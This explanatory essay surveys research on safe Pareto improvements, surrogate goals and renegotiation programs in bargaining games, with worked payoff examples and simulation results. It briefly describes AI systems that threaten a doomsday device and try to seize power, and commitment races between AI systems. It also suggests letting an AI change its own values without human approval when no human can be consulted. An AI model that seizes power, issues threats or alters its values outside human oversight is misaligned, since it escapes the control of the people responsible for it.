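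The problem becomes easy if the parties can invent new actions for their representatives and assign them any achievable payoffs. The commissions could play as if war were possible, and the countries could substitute a peaceful outcome whenever the result was war. An SPI then exists whenever at least one outcome that could occur by default can be improved for some party without making another worse off.

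Even then, insisting on safety can rule out an agreement that would be better on average. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, suppose the representatives are equally likely to reach an outcome worth 4 to Anna and 0 to Ben, or the reverse, so each party gets 2 on average. They could instead agree on an outcome worth 3 to each, but this isn't an SPI, because whoever would have got 4 would lose 1. No SPI would help at all, because neither default outcome can be improved for one party without hurting the other. An SPI guarantees that a party who was certain to win gives up nothing, but this guarantee also rules out compromises that other parties would gladly have made.

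### Promises that others can check

People rarely have representatives whose goals they can rewrite, and it is hard to prove that someone has adopted a new goal. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) therefore look for SPIs that rely only on promises about actions, which others can check afterwards.

The simplest safe Pareto improvement is a promise not to do something. In one example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract. Alice, a lawyer, benefits from adding loopholes, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which is worse for both. If Alice can credibly promise to leave out loopholes, Bob has no reason to insist. They still have to decide how much to demand from each other and may still fail to agree, but both are 1 unit better off in every outcome. If both make moderate demands, for example, they get 5 each instead of 4.

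Token games allow more elaborate agreements. In a token game, the parties first bind themselves to act in the original game according to the result of a second game, which they then play with symbols. Anna and Ben could each write a move on a piece of paper, then turn the papers over together. These moves matter only because the parties have agreed in advance what each combination will make them do. If the agreement calls for chance, they toss a coin that both can see. Anyone who knows the agreement, the papers and the coin toss can check whether they kept their word. A court could enforce the agreement, or the parties could keep it to protect their reputations for honesty.

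The parties play the token game themselves, for real payoffs. Unlike the commissions, they can't pretend that a harmless outcome is a disaster, so a clash between tokens must still hurt them. To keep the structure of the original game, the token game must replace each of a party's payoffs *v* with *mv* + *b*, using the same *m* and *b* for all of that party's payoffs. The parties must also be able to produce every new pair of payoffs.

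Actions that nobody would choose by default can help players achieve a safe Pareto improvement. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, two countries dispute part of a seaway opened by melting ice. Neither would normally claim the whole seaway, because that would provoke international outrage if the other country claimed only the disputed part. But if both claim all of it, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. If they use this outcome two thirds of the time and swap roles the other third, their average payoffs are 5 and 2, instead of the 5 and 0 they would have had if one country had won the disputed part.

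### A worked example

The later paper *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also allows the parties to pay each other. Its first example is Chicken with Concede, in which one player, here Ben, has a third option. Anna's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben dares | Ben swerves | Ben concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
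| **Anna swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Ben would never concede by default, because he gets more by swerving whatever Anna does. But conceding produces a total of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6. The parties can use the extra units in a token game where each payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5.

| | Ben's token: dare | Ben's token: swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's token: dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
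| **Anna's token: swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

They produce each pair of payoffs as follows:

- For (5, 3), Anna dares, Ben concedes and she pays him 3 of her 8 units.
- For (3, 5), they do the same, but she pays him 5.
- For (4, 4), she pays him 4.
- For (−2, −2), they both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12, using a shared random draw. Each then expects −9 × 5/12 + 3 × 7/12 = −2.

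Each party does at least as well in every cell as in the same cell of the original game. Both gain the most after a clash, 7 units each. A party who would have won 5 still gets 5, while the loser gets 3 instead of 1.

The token game keeps some chance of a real crash, even though the parties could always have Ben concede and share the 8 units, because the danger preserves the original game's structure. In the original game, Anna does 10 units better by swerving if Ben dares, and 2 better by daring if he swerves. The token game halves these differences to 5 and 1, so she should still dare whenever she thinks the chance that Ben will dare is below one in six. If both parties play the symmetric equilibrium, each dares one time in six in either game, and the average payoff rises from about 2.67 in the original game to 3.83 in the token game.

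### Why some games have no token SPI

The same method fails in the original game between Anna and Ben. If one or both of them yield, they already share all 10 units, so neither can gain unless the other loses. The payoffs in those three outcomes must therefore stay the same, including Anna's 8 and 5. The only straight line through both of those points leaves every other payoff unchanged too, including the 0 she gets from a clash.

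This reasoning leads to a general test for two players. An outcome is unimprovable if the parties can't make one of them better off without making the other worse off. If no outcome that could occur by default is unimprovable, a token SPI exists. If two or more default outcomes are unimprovable and have different payoffs, no token SPI exists. If exactly one is unimprovable, its payoffs again have to stay fixed. A party's other payoffs can then change only if the fixed payoff is that party's best or worst, because a line that raises the payoffs on one side of a fixed point lowers those on the other. Even then, the parties must be able to produce the new payoffs. A computer can check all this quickly for any number of players, so finding token SPIs avoids the NP-completeness of the earlier problem.

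### Burning units and paying each other

The later paper adds three kinds of commitment. One is money burning, in which the parties bind themselves to destroy part of their own payoffs after certain token results. Surprisingly, this can make an SPI possible. Suppose the agreement has to raise Anna's payoff in one outcome from 4 to 5 while leaving Ben's at 0, but the parties can give her 5 only by giving him 5 as well. Ben can burn his 5 units, which leaves him no worse off than he would have been by default. If he kept them, his incentives in the token game would change.

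With money burning, a two-player game with exactly one Pareto-optimal pair of payoffs has an SPI if that pair includes at least one player's best payoff and that player could also have received a different payoff. A game with two or more Pareto-optimal pairs still has no SPI. When money burning allows an SPI that ordinary token games couldn't provide, that SPI benefits only one player.

Payments between the parties are more powerful because only the total payoff of an outcome then matters. If every outcome that could occur by default falls short of the highest possible total, the parties can always share the difference. If some reach it, an SPI requires a party who gets the same payoff in all those that do. That payoff must be the party's best or worst, but not its only possible one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the parties can transfer any amount without loss and that a unit is worth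 the same to both.

In one of their examples, Anna and Ben play a slightly uneven game of Chicken. They get (−9, −9) if both dare, (6, 1) if only Anna dares, (1, 5) if only Ben does and (3, 3) if neither does. With payments, they can turn each of Anna's payoffs *v* into 0.8*v* + 1.2 and leave Ben's unchanged, without needing a dominated action. Anna then gets −6 instead of −9 if both dare, and 2 instead of 1 if only Ben does. To give her 2, they act as though only she had dared, and she pays Ben 4 of her 6 units.

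Ben gains nothing from this agreement, and Anna can't safely pay him to join it. She already gets 6 when she wins, and no outcome has a higher total, so paying him a fee in advance would leave her worse off whenever she would have won.

### Selling the cost of a clash

Payments don't help in the original game either. Three of its outcomes reach the highest total of 10, and Anna gets a different payoff in each. The parties need an outside bettor to find an SPI there.

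Suppose Anna and Ben agree that if both insist in the token game, they will split the 10 units evenly but then hand them all to whoever holds a security. This leaves them with nothing, as a real clash would, so each has the same reason to yield as before. The security pays nothing in the other three outcomes. They sell the security in advance and share the price equally, so both gain whatever happens.

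If a buyer expects Anna and Ben to play the symmetric equilibrium, in which there is a 36% chance that both insist and clash, the security is worth 3.6 units, and they get 1.8 each. This raises their average payoffs from 3.2 to 5, as much as an even split would give them, although they never agreed to one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, in general, if the buyer pays the security's full expected value, the parties' expected total under the buyer's probabilities equals the highest total the game allows. A buyer who put the chance of a clash at only 5% would pay 0.5 units, and each party would gain 0.25 units.

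Someone still has to estimate the chance of a clash, but it is now an outsider with no stake in the dispute. The buyer can lose money, so the arrangement is an ordinary bet for the buyer and an SPI only for the parties. For the sale not to affect their play, three conditions must hold:

- Before the sale, Anna and Ben commit to nothing beyond the token game, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely.
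- The buyer can't influence how they play.
- Neither of them learns anything from the price about how the other will play. They could leave the money with a third party until they have finished.

If no outsider will assign a probability to conflict, two pairs of bargainers in separate disputes could swap securities. Each pair would then receive whatever surplus the other had to give away. Selling or swapping securities makes an SPI available in almost any game where the parties might fail to reach the highest total payoff.

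### Parties who can reveal what they would have done

Idealized parties might not need tokens. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* also considers parties who can credibly reveal how they would have played by default. They can agree to replace each default outcome with one at least as good for both, even if the new payoffs don't keep the old structure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an SPI then exists whenever at least one possible outcome could be improved for one party without making the other worse off. Anna and Ben could replace a clash with an even split and leave the other outcomes unchanged.

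Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a strong assumption, but give cases where it might hold, such as a player known to copy a public figure's strategy. Extrapolated selves who can foresee each other's conclusions could nearly satisfy it. The strategies they reveal must be the ones they would have played without the agreement. If Anna could adjust her default in response to the agreement, she would insist more often, since she would no longer lose anything from a clash.

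### How often SPIs exist

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. They drew each payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game and method, they recorded whether an SPI existed and how much the best one raised the parties' combined payoff, giving equal weight to every outcome left after removing dominated actions. They left out outside bettors because their theorems already show that this method nearly always works.

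The table averages the results over all sizes. The last column uses a stronger rule for removing actions, called mixed dominance.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain | Games with an SPI under mixed dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 | 10.0% |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 13.8% |
| Representatives with new goals | 6.4% | 0.042 | 8.5% |
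| Representatives, with copied actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 9.5% |
| Representatives, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 18.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 13.5% |
| Token game, with money burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 16.4% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 51.6% |

(With copied actions, the parties can list one action several times and tell their representatives to value the copies differently.)

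Token games with payments stand out, yielding an SPI in nearly half the games and about three times the average gain of most other methods. Money burning adds less than 2 percentage points to ordinary token games. The results were similar when Sauerberg and Oesterheld drew the payoffs from a normal distribution. Finding SPIs for representatives is NP-complete, but the games were small enough for the main run to finish in about 17 hours on a laptop.

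Under mixed dominance, players also drop an action if some random mixture of their other actions always does better. This leaves fewer default outcomes to improve and makes SPIs more common with every method. Sauerberg and Oesterheld report a relative increase of 11.3% to 53.4%, though their detailed results show 54.1% for token games with money burning. The increase is smallest for token games with payments, which already produced SPIs most often. The stronger rule doesn't always make an SPI more likely in a particular game, because it may leave only an outcome that is already the best for everyone.

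Random games are a rough guide to real disputes. Most have no pattern of conflict, and larger ones seldom have dominated actions to remove. In many bargaining problems, including the division of 10 units, several outcomes in which one party gives in reach the highest total but split it differently. Token games with payments can't help with those problems, so their success in 46% of random games may overstate how often they would help against a holdout.

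### Choosing between SPIs

When a game has more than one SPI, the parties may disagree about which to use, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. They imagine giving both sides in the Demand Game another unarmed way of demanding the desert. If both choose this option, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. Aliceland would prefer to replace war with this outcome, while Bobbesia would prefer the original SPI. Anna could likewise refuse every agreement except the one she likes best.

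Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can accept whichever SPI the other side asks for, as long as the parties can't safely improve it further. Ben would get less than he might have, but he would never be worse off than without an SPI, and in many disputes he would still gain from avoiding a clash. If both parties take this approach, they need some way to choose an SPI, and in a symmetric game they might choose a symmetric one.

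To measure how serious the problem is, Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat the available SPIs as options in a second bargaining problem, whose disagreement point is playing the original game. They value each SPI for each party by that party's average gain across the default outcomes. They then sort the random games by who can gain and whether the parties have the same favourite SPI. Where the favourites differ, they calculate the share of the largest possible gain that a party gets if the other's favourite is chosen, and the share each gets under the Nash bargaining solution.

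| Method | Only one party can gain | Both can gain, same favourite | Both can gain, different favourites | Share of gain at the other's favourite | Share of gain at the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives with new goals | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% | 46% | 82% |
| Representatives, with payments | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% | 7% | 54% |
| Token game | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game, with money burning | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 14% | 68% |
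| Token game, with payments | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% | 9% | 62% |

These results qualify the success of token games with payments. In 71% of the games where that method finds an SPI, only one party can gain from it. Both can gain in about 13% of all games, and in most of those they want different SPIs. Payments worsen this disagreement because they let the parties shift gains from one to the other. Instructing representatives leads to far fewer such disputes, but it also produces fewer SPIs and depends on goals that are hard to verify.

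If Anna gets her favourite token game with payments, Ben keeps on average only 9% of the most he could have gained. That is still better for him than no SPI, so if he decides case by case he will accept it, just as he accepted 2 units out of 10. He could instead use the acceptance rule and sometimes refuse, but after each refusal they would play the original game and risk a clash.

The problem may be harder than these figures suggest, because they assume that both parties know what each SPI is worth to the other. An SPI's worth to a party depends on what that party expects from the original game, and a party may gain by misstating its expectations. If Anna claims that she would almost certainly have won, she can also claim that an SPI that improves only the outcome of a clash is worth very little to her, and ask for one that gives her more.

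## Whether parties would accept these arrangements without raising their demands

An SPI that keeps the structure of a game also keeps each party's reason to hold out. In Chicken, Anna still gains 3 units by insisting when Ben yields, so she still wants him to believe that she will insist. The SPI changes only how much a clash harms them. But people who expect less harm from a clash may be more willing to risk one. If Ben expects Anna to respond to an SPI by demanding more, he may do better to refuse it.

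### A softer clash

Suppose Anna and Ben send representatives who play the symmetric equilibrium of their original game, which is worth an average of 3.2 units to each party. Anna and Ben then agree to make a clash less harmful, so that each gets 1 unit from it, but they tell their representatives to keep treating it as worth nothing. The representatives play as before, and each party's average payoff rises to 3.56 units.

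Now suppose the representatives act on the true payoffs instead. If Ben's representative insists with probability *q*, Anna's does better by insisting whenever

$$8(1-q)+q > 5(1-q)+2q$$

This holds for any *q* below 3/4, whereas the limit used to be 3/5. In the new symmetric equilibrium, each representative insists three quarters of the time.

| | Each insists | They clash | Each party's average |
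|---|---|---|---|
| Clash worth 0 | 60% | 36% | 3.20 |
| Clash worth 1, representatives play as before | 60% | 36% | 3.56 |
| Clash worth 1, representatives respond to it | 75% | 56% | 2.75 |

In the last row, both parties end up worse off than if they had left the clash unchanged, even though every combination of moves gives each of them at least as much as it did before.

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by giving the representatives goals that make a clash look as bad as ever. But those goals don't restrain the people who choose the representatives. Anna knows she will get 1 unit from a clash whatever her representative believes, so she may hire a tougher one, a problem insurers call moral hazard.

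### The merchant and the bandits

One critic of SPIs illustrates the problem using the example of a merchant whose caravan carries $10 of goods through a forest full of bandits. The merchant and the bandits each spend $1 on food. If the bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, they trample $2 of goods and the two sides split the rest equally, which leaves each with $3. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides, leaving each at −$2. By default, the caravan gives in.

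Under a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), the bandits come unarmed and the caravan treats their demand as if they were armed. If the caravan gives in, nobody tramples anything and each side gets $4. If it resists, the caravan keeps $9 and the bandits lose the $1 they spent on food. Either way, both sides do better than if the bandits had brought weapons.

But the merchant decides how the caravan will respond. Against armed bandits, he gets $3 if he tells it to give in and −$2 if he tells it to resist. Against unarmed bandits, he gets $4 if it gives in and $9 if it resists. So once he expects them to come unarmed, he orders the caravan to resist, and the bandits end up with −$1 instead of the $3 they had before the SPI. If the merchant can see their choice before giving his orders, they do best to refuse the SPI and keep their weapons.

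Few people would mind if the bandits gave up and became farmers. But the same payoffs could apply to rangers who charge caravans for keeping the forest clear of monsters. If the rangers gave up because caravans had stopped paying them, the merchant would have to stay home, and both sides would lose a deal worth $3 to each.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose some merchants always resist, others always give in, and newcomers copy whoever earns more. Once more than half of the bandits come unarmed, resisting earns more, so it spreads. The critic thinks such a shift could be extremely hard to prevent or even notice, because others can't tell from a tough policy why its owner chose it.

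Supporters reply that the bandits should insist on a stronger promise before they disarm. The merchant would have to promise both to treat unarmed demands like armed ones and to choose his policy as if every bandit still carried a weapon. The critic agrees that this would work, but doubts that many people could keep such a promise. After years of unarmed bandits, the merchant may have no idea what he would have done if the bandits had stayed armed.

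The promise is easier to keep in an isolated negotiation. Each party could send a lawyer and pay them in proportion to the payoffs of the modified game. The lawyers may know that their clients don't really care about those payoffs, but the lawyers' fees depend on them, so a client gains nothing by begging a lawyer to be tougher. A client could still hire an unusually aggressive lawyer for the occasion, though this would be harder for a client who always uses the same lawyer.

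Private information also makes a deal harder to reach. An agreement that makes a clash worth 1 unit to each party leaves a party worse off if, unknown to the other side, the clash would have been worth 2 to them. A trusted third party could learn both sides' payoffs and design an agreement that is safe for both. In repeated dealings, Anna might also refuse an SPI that would benefit her, hoping that Ben will offer a better one next time.

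If SPIs worked, we might expect people to use them already, and perhaps they do, as when two people shout at each other instead of fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy, though it expects SPIs to differ from both in important ways. Explicit agreements may be rare because people find it hard to bind themselves, and because a single caravan that ignores unarmed bandits can lead them to rearm. Some agreements would also be undesirable, as two companies could use an SPI to avoid a price war at their customers' expense.

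### Three reasons to decline

In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives three reasons why a party might decline an SPI that would make everyone better off:

- Other people who take part may bargain harder, as the merchant does.
- People who refuse to take part may bargain harder against those who do.
- The parties may insist on different SPIs, and so repeat the dispute that the SPI was meant to soften.

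Anna can protect herself by agreeing only if Ben's demands don't rise when he takes part. But this doesn't protect her if he stays out and treats her willingness to join as a sign that she fears a clash. She then has to rely on her beliefs about people who refuse SPIs.

### What counts as a higher demand

To hold Ben to his old demands, Anna has to know what he would have demanded otherwise. The Center proposes two ways of defining this, but isn't confident it will keep either after more thought.

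A party satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands whether or not the other party takes part. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it would have made the same demands had it known beforehand that the other party would not take part. In the Center's example, someone demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other party takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had they known beforehand that the other party would not. This person satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

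Suppose Anna expects Ben to join an SPI, so she fixes her demand at 6 units instead of 5. Ben faces that demand whether or not he joins, but a clash will hurt him less if he does. Participation independence therefore gives him a reason to accept.

Yet he may be worse off than if Anna had never heard of SPIs. If he refuses both the SPI and any share below 5, her higher demand leads to a real clash that a demand for 5 would have avoided. Foreknowledge independence rules this out. Anyone who built an SPI into an AI system could then be sure that it wouldn't raise the system's demands, and so wouldn't increase the risk of conflict with parties who reject SPIs. The Center says the idea draws partly on Baumann's requirement that a surrogate goal be neutral towards threateners. Some researchers think foreknowledge independence is important, but the Center finds the exact argument for requiring it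 less clear than the one for participation independence.

The choice of test affects when Ben should adopt a surrogate goal. If he plans to adopt one next month but sets his demands today, he knows that threats will target something he doesn't yet care about, so he can ask for a lot without worrying about them. If he adopts the goal first, he already cares about it when he sets his demands. Oesterheld, whom the Center quotes, sees a similar problem for someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI with surrogate goals in 20 years. That plan might change many of their decisions in the meantime, including how to train the AI.

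### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when a party that cares only about its own expected payoff would take part. In their model, each party submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action.

Parties can still clash when their programs read each other's code. In one of their games, adapted here, Anna and Ben each submit a program to choose one of three time slots for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Anna and 1 to Ben, slot 2 is worth 1 to Anna and 3 to Ben, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, both get 0. Anna thinks Ben's program will probably pick slot 2 unless it faces a program that always picks slot 1, in which case it will pick slot 1 too. She therefore submits a program that always picks slot 1. Ben makes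 the same guess about her and submits a program that always picks slot 2, so both get 0.

A renegotiation program gives them a second chance. It works as follows:

1. The program checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it bargains as its owner originally planned.
2. If both renegotiate, each program works out what would happen if both followed their owners' original plans.
3. Each program proposes a replacement for that outcome that is at least as good for both parties.
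4. If the proposals match, both programs carry them out. If they don't, both return to the original plans.

If both programs propose slot 3 after a clash, Anna and Ben each get 1 instead of 0. Two countries about to go to war over a territory could similarly hold a lottery for it, with each country's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war.

Renegotiation can still lead to a bad outcome. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands. Because the demands are incompatible, both systems try to seize power, but the doomsday device isn't used.

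Anna never loses by adding renegotiation to her plan, as long as Ben doesn't punish her for it. If his program doesn't renegotiate, or makes a different proposal, she gets what her original plan would have got her. If the proposals match, she gets at least as much. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that each party will renegotiate, assuming that a party who expects the same payoff either way prefers to do so.

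### A floor under the clash

Matching proposals are hard to arrange when Anna and Ben prefer different replacements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both parties. The parties don't have to fight over the rule, because each can offset a bias in it by choosing a different set.

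The main theorem guarantees each party at least what it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least, where an outcome is efficient if neither party can gain without the other losing. In the original game of Chicken, this floor is 2 units, the payoff from yielding to someone who insists. After a clash, Anna adds to her set every outcome that gives Ben exactly 2 and her at least 2, and Ben does the same with the roles reversed. Both add the outcome that gives each of them 2, so neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded fully.

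These additions are safe for Anna because they offer Ben no more than he could have had by yielding. Yudkowsky's principle for unfair bargains has a similar purpose. If she also offered him 5, he might remove her favourite outcomes from his own set to make sure of getting it, so the guarantee stops at the floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, with some beliefs, the parties won't improve on that guarantee. Anna's set must also depend on Ben's program, because otherwise an offer of 2 each might replace something better that he would have accepted.

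The floor is most valuable when a clash is much worse than conceding. In the game of Chicken where each driver loses 100 in a crash and a driver who swerves alone loses 1, the floor reduces each driver's loss from 100 to 1. In the original game, it saves 4 of the 10 units. But if Anna and Ben can divide the units however they like, the efficient outcome that Ben likes least gives all 10 to Anna. His floor is then 0, the same as having no deal, so the theorem does not protect him from a holdout who walks away.

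A floor can also encourage holding out. If it makes a clash worth 2 units to each party in the original game, Ben gets 2 against an insistent Anna whether he insists or yields. If she yields, he gets 8 by insisting and 5 by yielding. Insisting therefore never leaves him worse off and may gain him 3 units, and the same is true for Anna. If both count on the floor, they may insist every time and get 2 each, less than the 3.2 they averaged without it.

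This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only the floor and compares each plan with the same plan plus renegotiation. The parties in the model satisfy participation independence because they choose their programs independently. But they may not satisfy foreknowledge independence, since each might insist only because it expects the other to renegotiate.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorem depends on the parties committing independently. If Anna can announce her program first, she may influence Ben's choice, and the parties may end up in a commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument survives without independence, but wants to check this more carefully. An early decision to renegotiate might also reveal some of a party's private information. The theorem also depends on Anna not treating her own choice as evidence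 about Ben's. That assumption is reasonable for strangers but much less so for extrapolated selves who reason alike, especially if they follow updateless decision theory.

Each party must also be able to check what the other's program would have done in other circumstances. Ben can see what Anna demands when he joins, but that doesn't confirm she would have demanded the same if he had stayed out. In the model he can read her code, but people and organizations rarely offer that much access. The Center suggests that a surrogate goal might make this check unnecessary. If Anna gave an AI a surrogate goal and left all the bargaining to it, Ben would only have to verify the change of goal. Whether this works is an open question.

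The most debatable assumption is that Ben won't punish Anna for taking part. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that if his program doesn't renegotiate with hers, it responds to her as it would have to her original plan. They find it implausible that he would respond differently when her program treats him just as her original plan would have. The Center adds that if Anna offers the floor only to people who don't bargain harder against her, Ben would lose the floor by bargaining harder, so it gives him no reason to do so.

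That argument assumes that Ben looks closely at Anna's program. He might prefer not to, because a party who responds to every detail of another's plan is easier to manipulate. If he checks only whether she uses SPIs, he may demand more from everyone who uses them.

The published version of the program also has a flaw, which the Center credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out. The program offers the floor to anyone who uses the same general type of program, however hard they bargain over the replacement. Suppose Ben's set includes an even split as well as the outcome that gives him 8. Once he knows that Anna will always accept 2 units each, he can drop the even split and hold out for 8. If this fails, he still gets 2 instead of 0. Anna could prevent this by offering the floor only if he doesn't narrow his set in response. The Center thinks this repair looks straightforward but hasn't formally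 confirmed that it works.

### Why compare only with the default?

Oesterheld has pointed out another gap in the case for surrogate goals and SPIs. An SPI in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model improves on the representatives' default instructions, but it isn't necessarily better than the parties' other options.

In the example with the softer clash, the SPI raises Anna's average from 3.2 units to 3.56. She could instead order her representative to insist no matter what happens. If Ben's representative learned of this order and yielded, she would get 8. She would then have no reason to choose the SPI merely because it improves on the default, since she wouldn't have chosen the default either.

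One reply is to drop the special default. DiGiovanni and colleagues design their SPI to improve on any plan a party might choose, including a plan to insist on its demands whatever happens. Anna can add renegotiation to that plan, so she doesn't have to choose between her favourite commitment and an SPI. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards this as one way to close the gap. This works only if adding renegotiation in advance is in each party's interest, which depends on the assumptions about independence, verification and punishment.

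Oesterheld also discusses having a party adopt a surrogate goal first and only then consider other commitments. Ben would then choose among much the same commitments as before, but with less to lose if they led to a clash. If he committed to a demand first, he might no longer be able to persuade Anna that the surrogate goal had not influenced the demand.

### Commitments that come too early

Parties could lose the chance to use SPIs before they understand them, since the order of decisions may matter. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but it isn't certain enough to ignore the possibility that they won't, given how much damage a conflict between them could do.

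An early commitment can remove the other side's reason to take part in these arrangements. In a commitment race, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. Each could promise to drop its demand if the two were incompatible, but it might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more. Both may therefore prefer to commit unconditionally. If these commitments don't allow renegotiation, the successors can't compromise even if both want to.

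Strict refusal carries the same risk. If Ben commits to walking away from anyone who demands more than 5 units, whatever they offer afterwards, he also rules out any fallback agreement that could replace the clash. He would do better to refuse the demand but stay free to accept a fallback that gives Anna no more than she could have had by conceding.

Other rules could make an SPI impossible to carry out. The Center imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, to prevent it from acquiring goals they don't want. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

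The Center plans to look for more cases like this and to test whether AI models recommend commitments that rule out SPIs. Its informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject. It also acknowledges that its efforts could backfire, since teaching AI systems to be wary of early commitments might delay the commitments that SPIs depend on.
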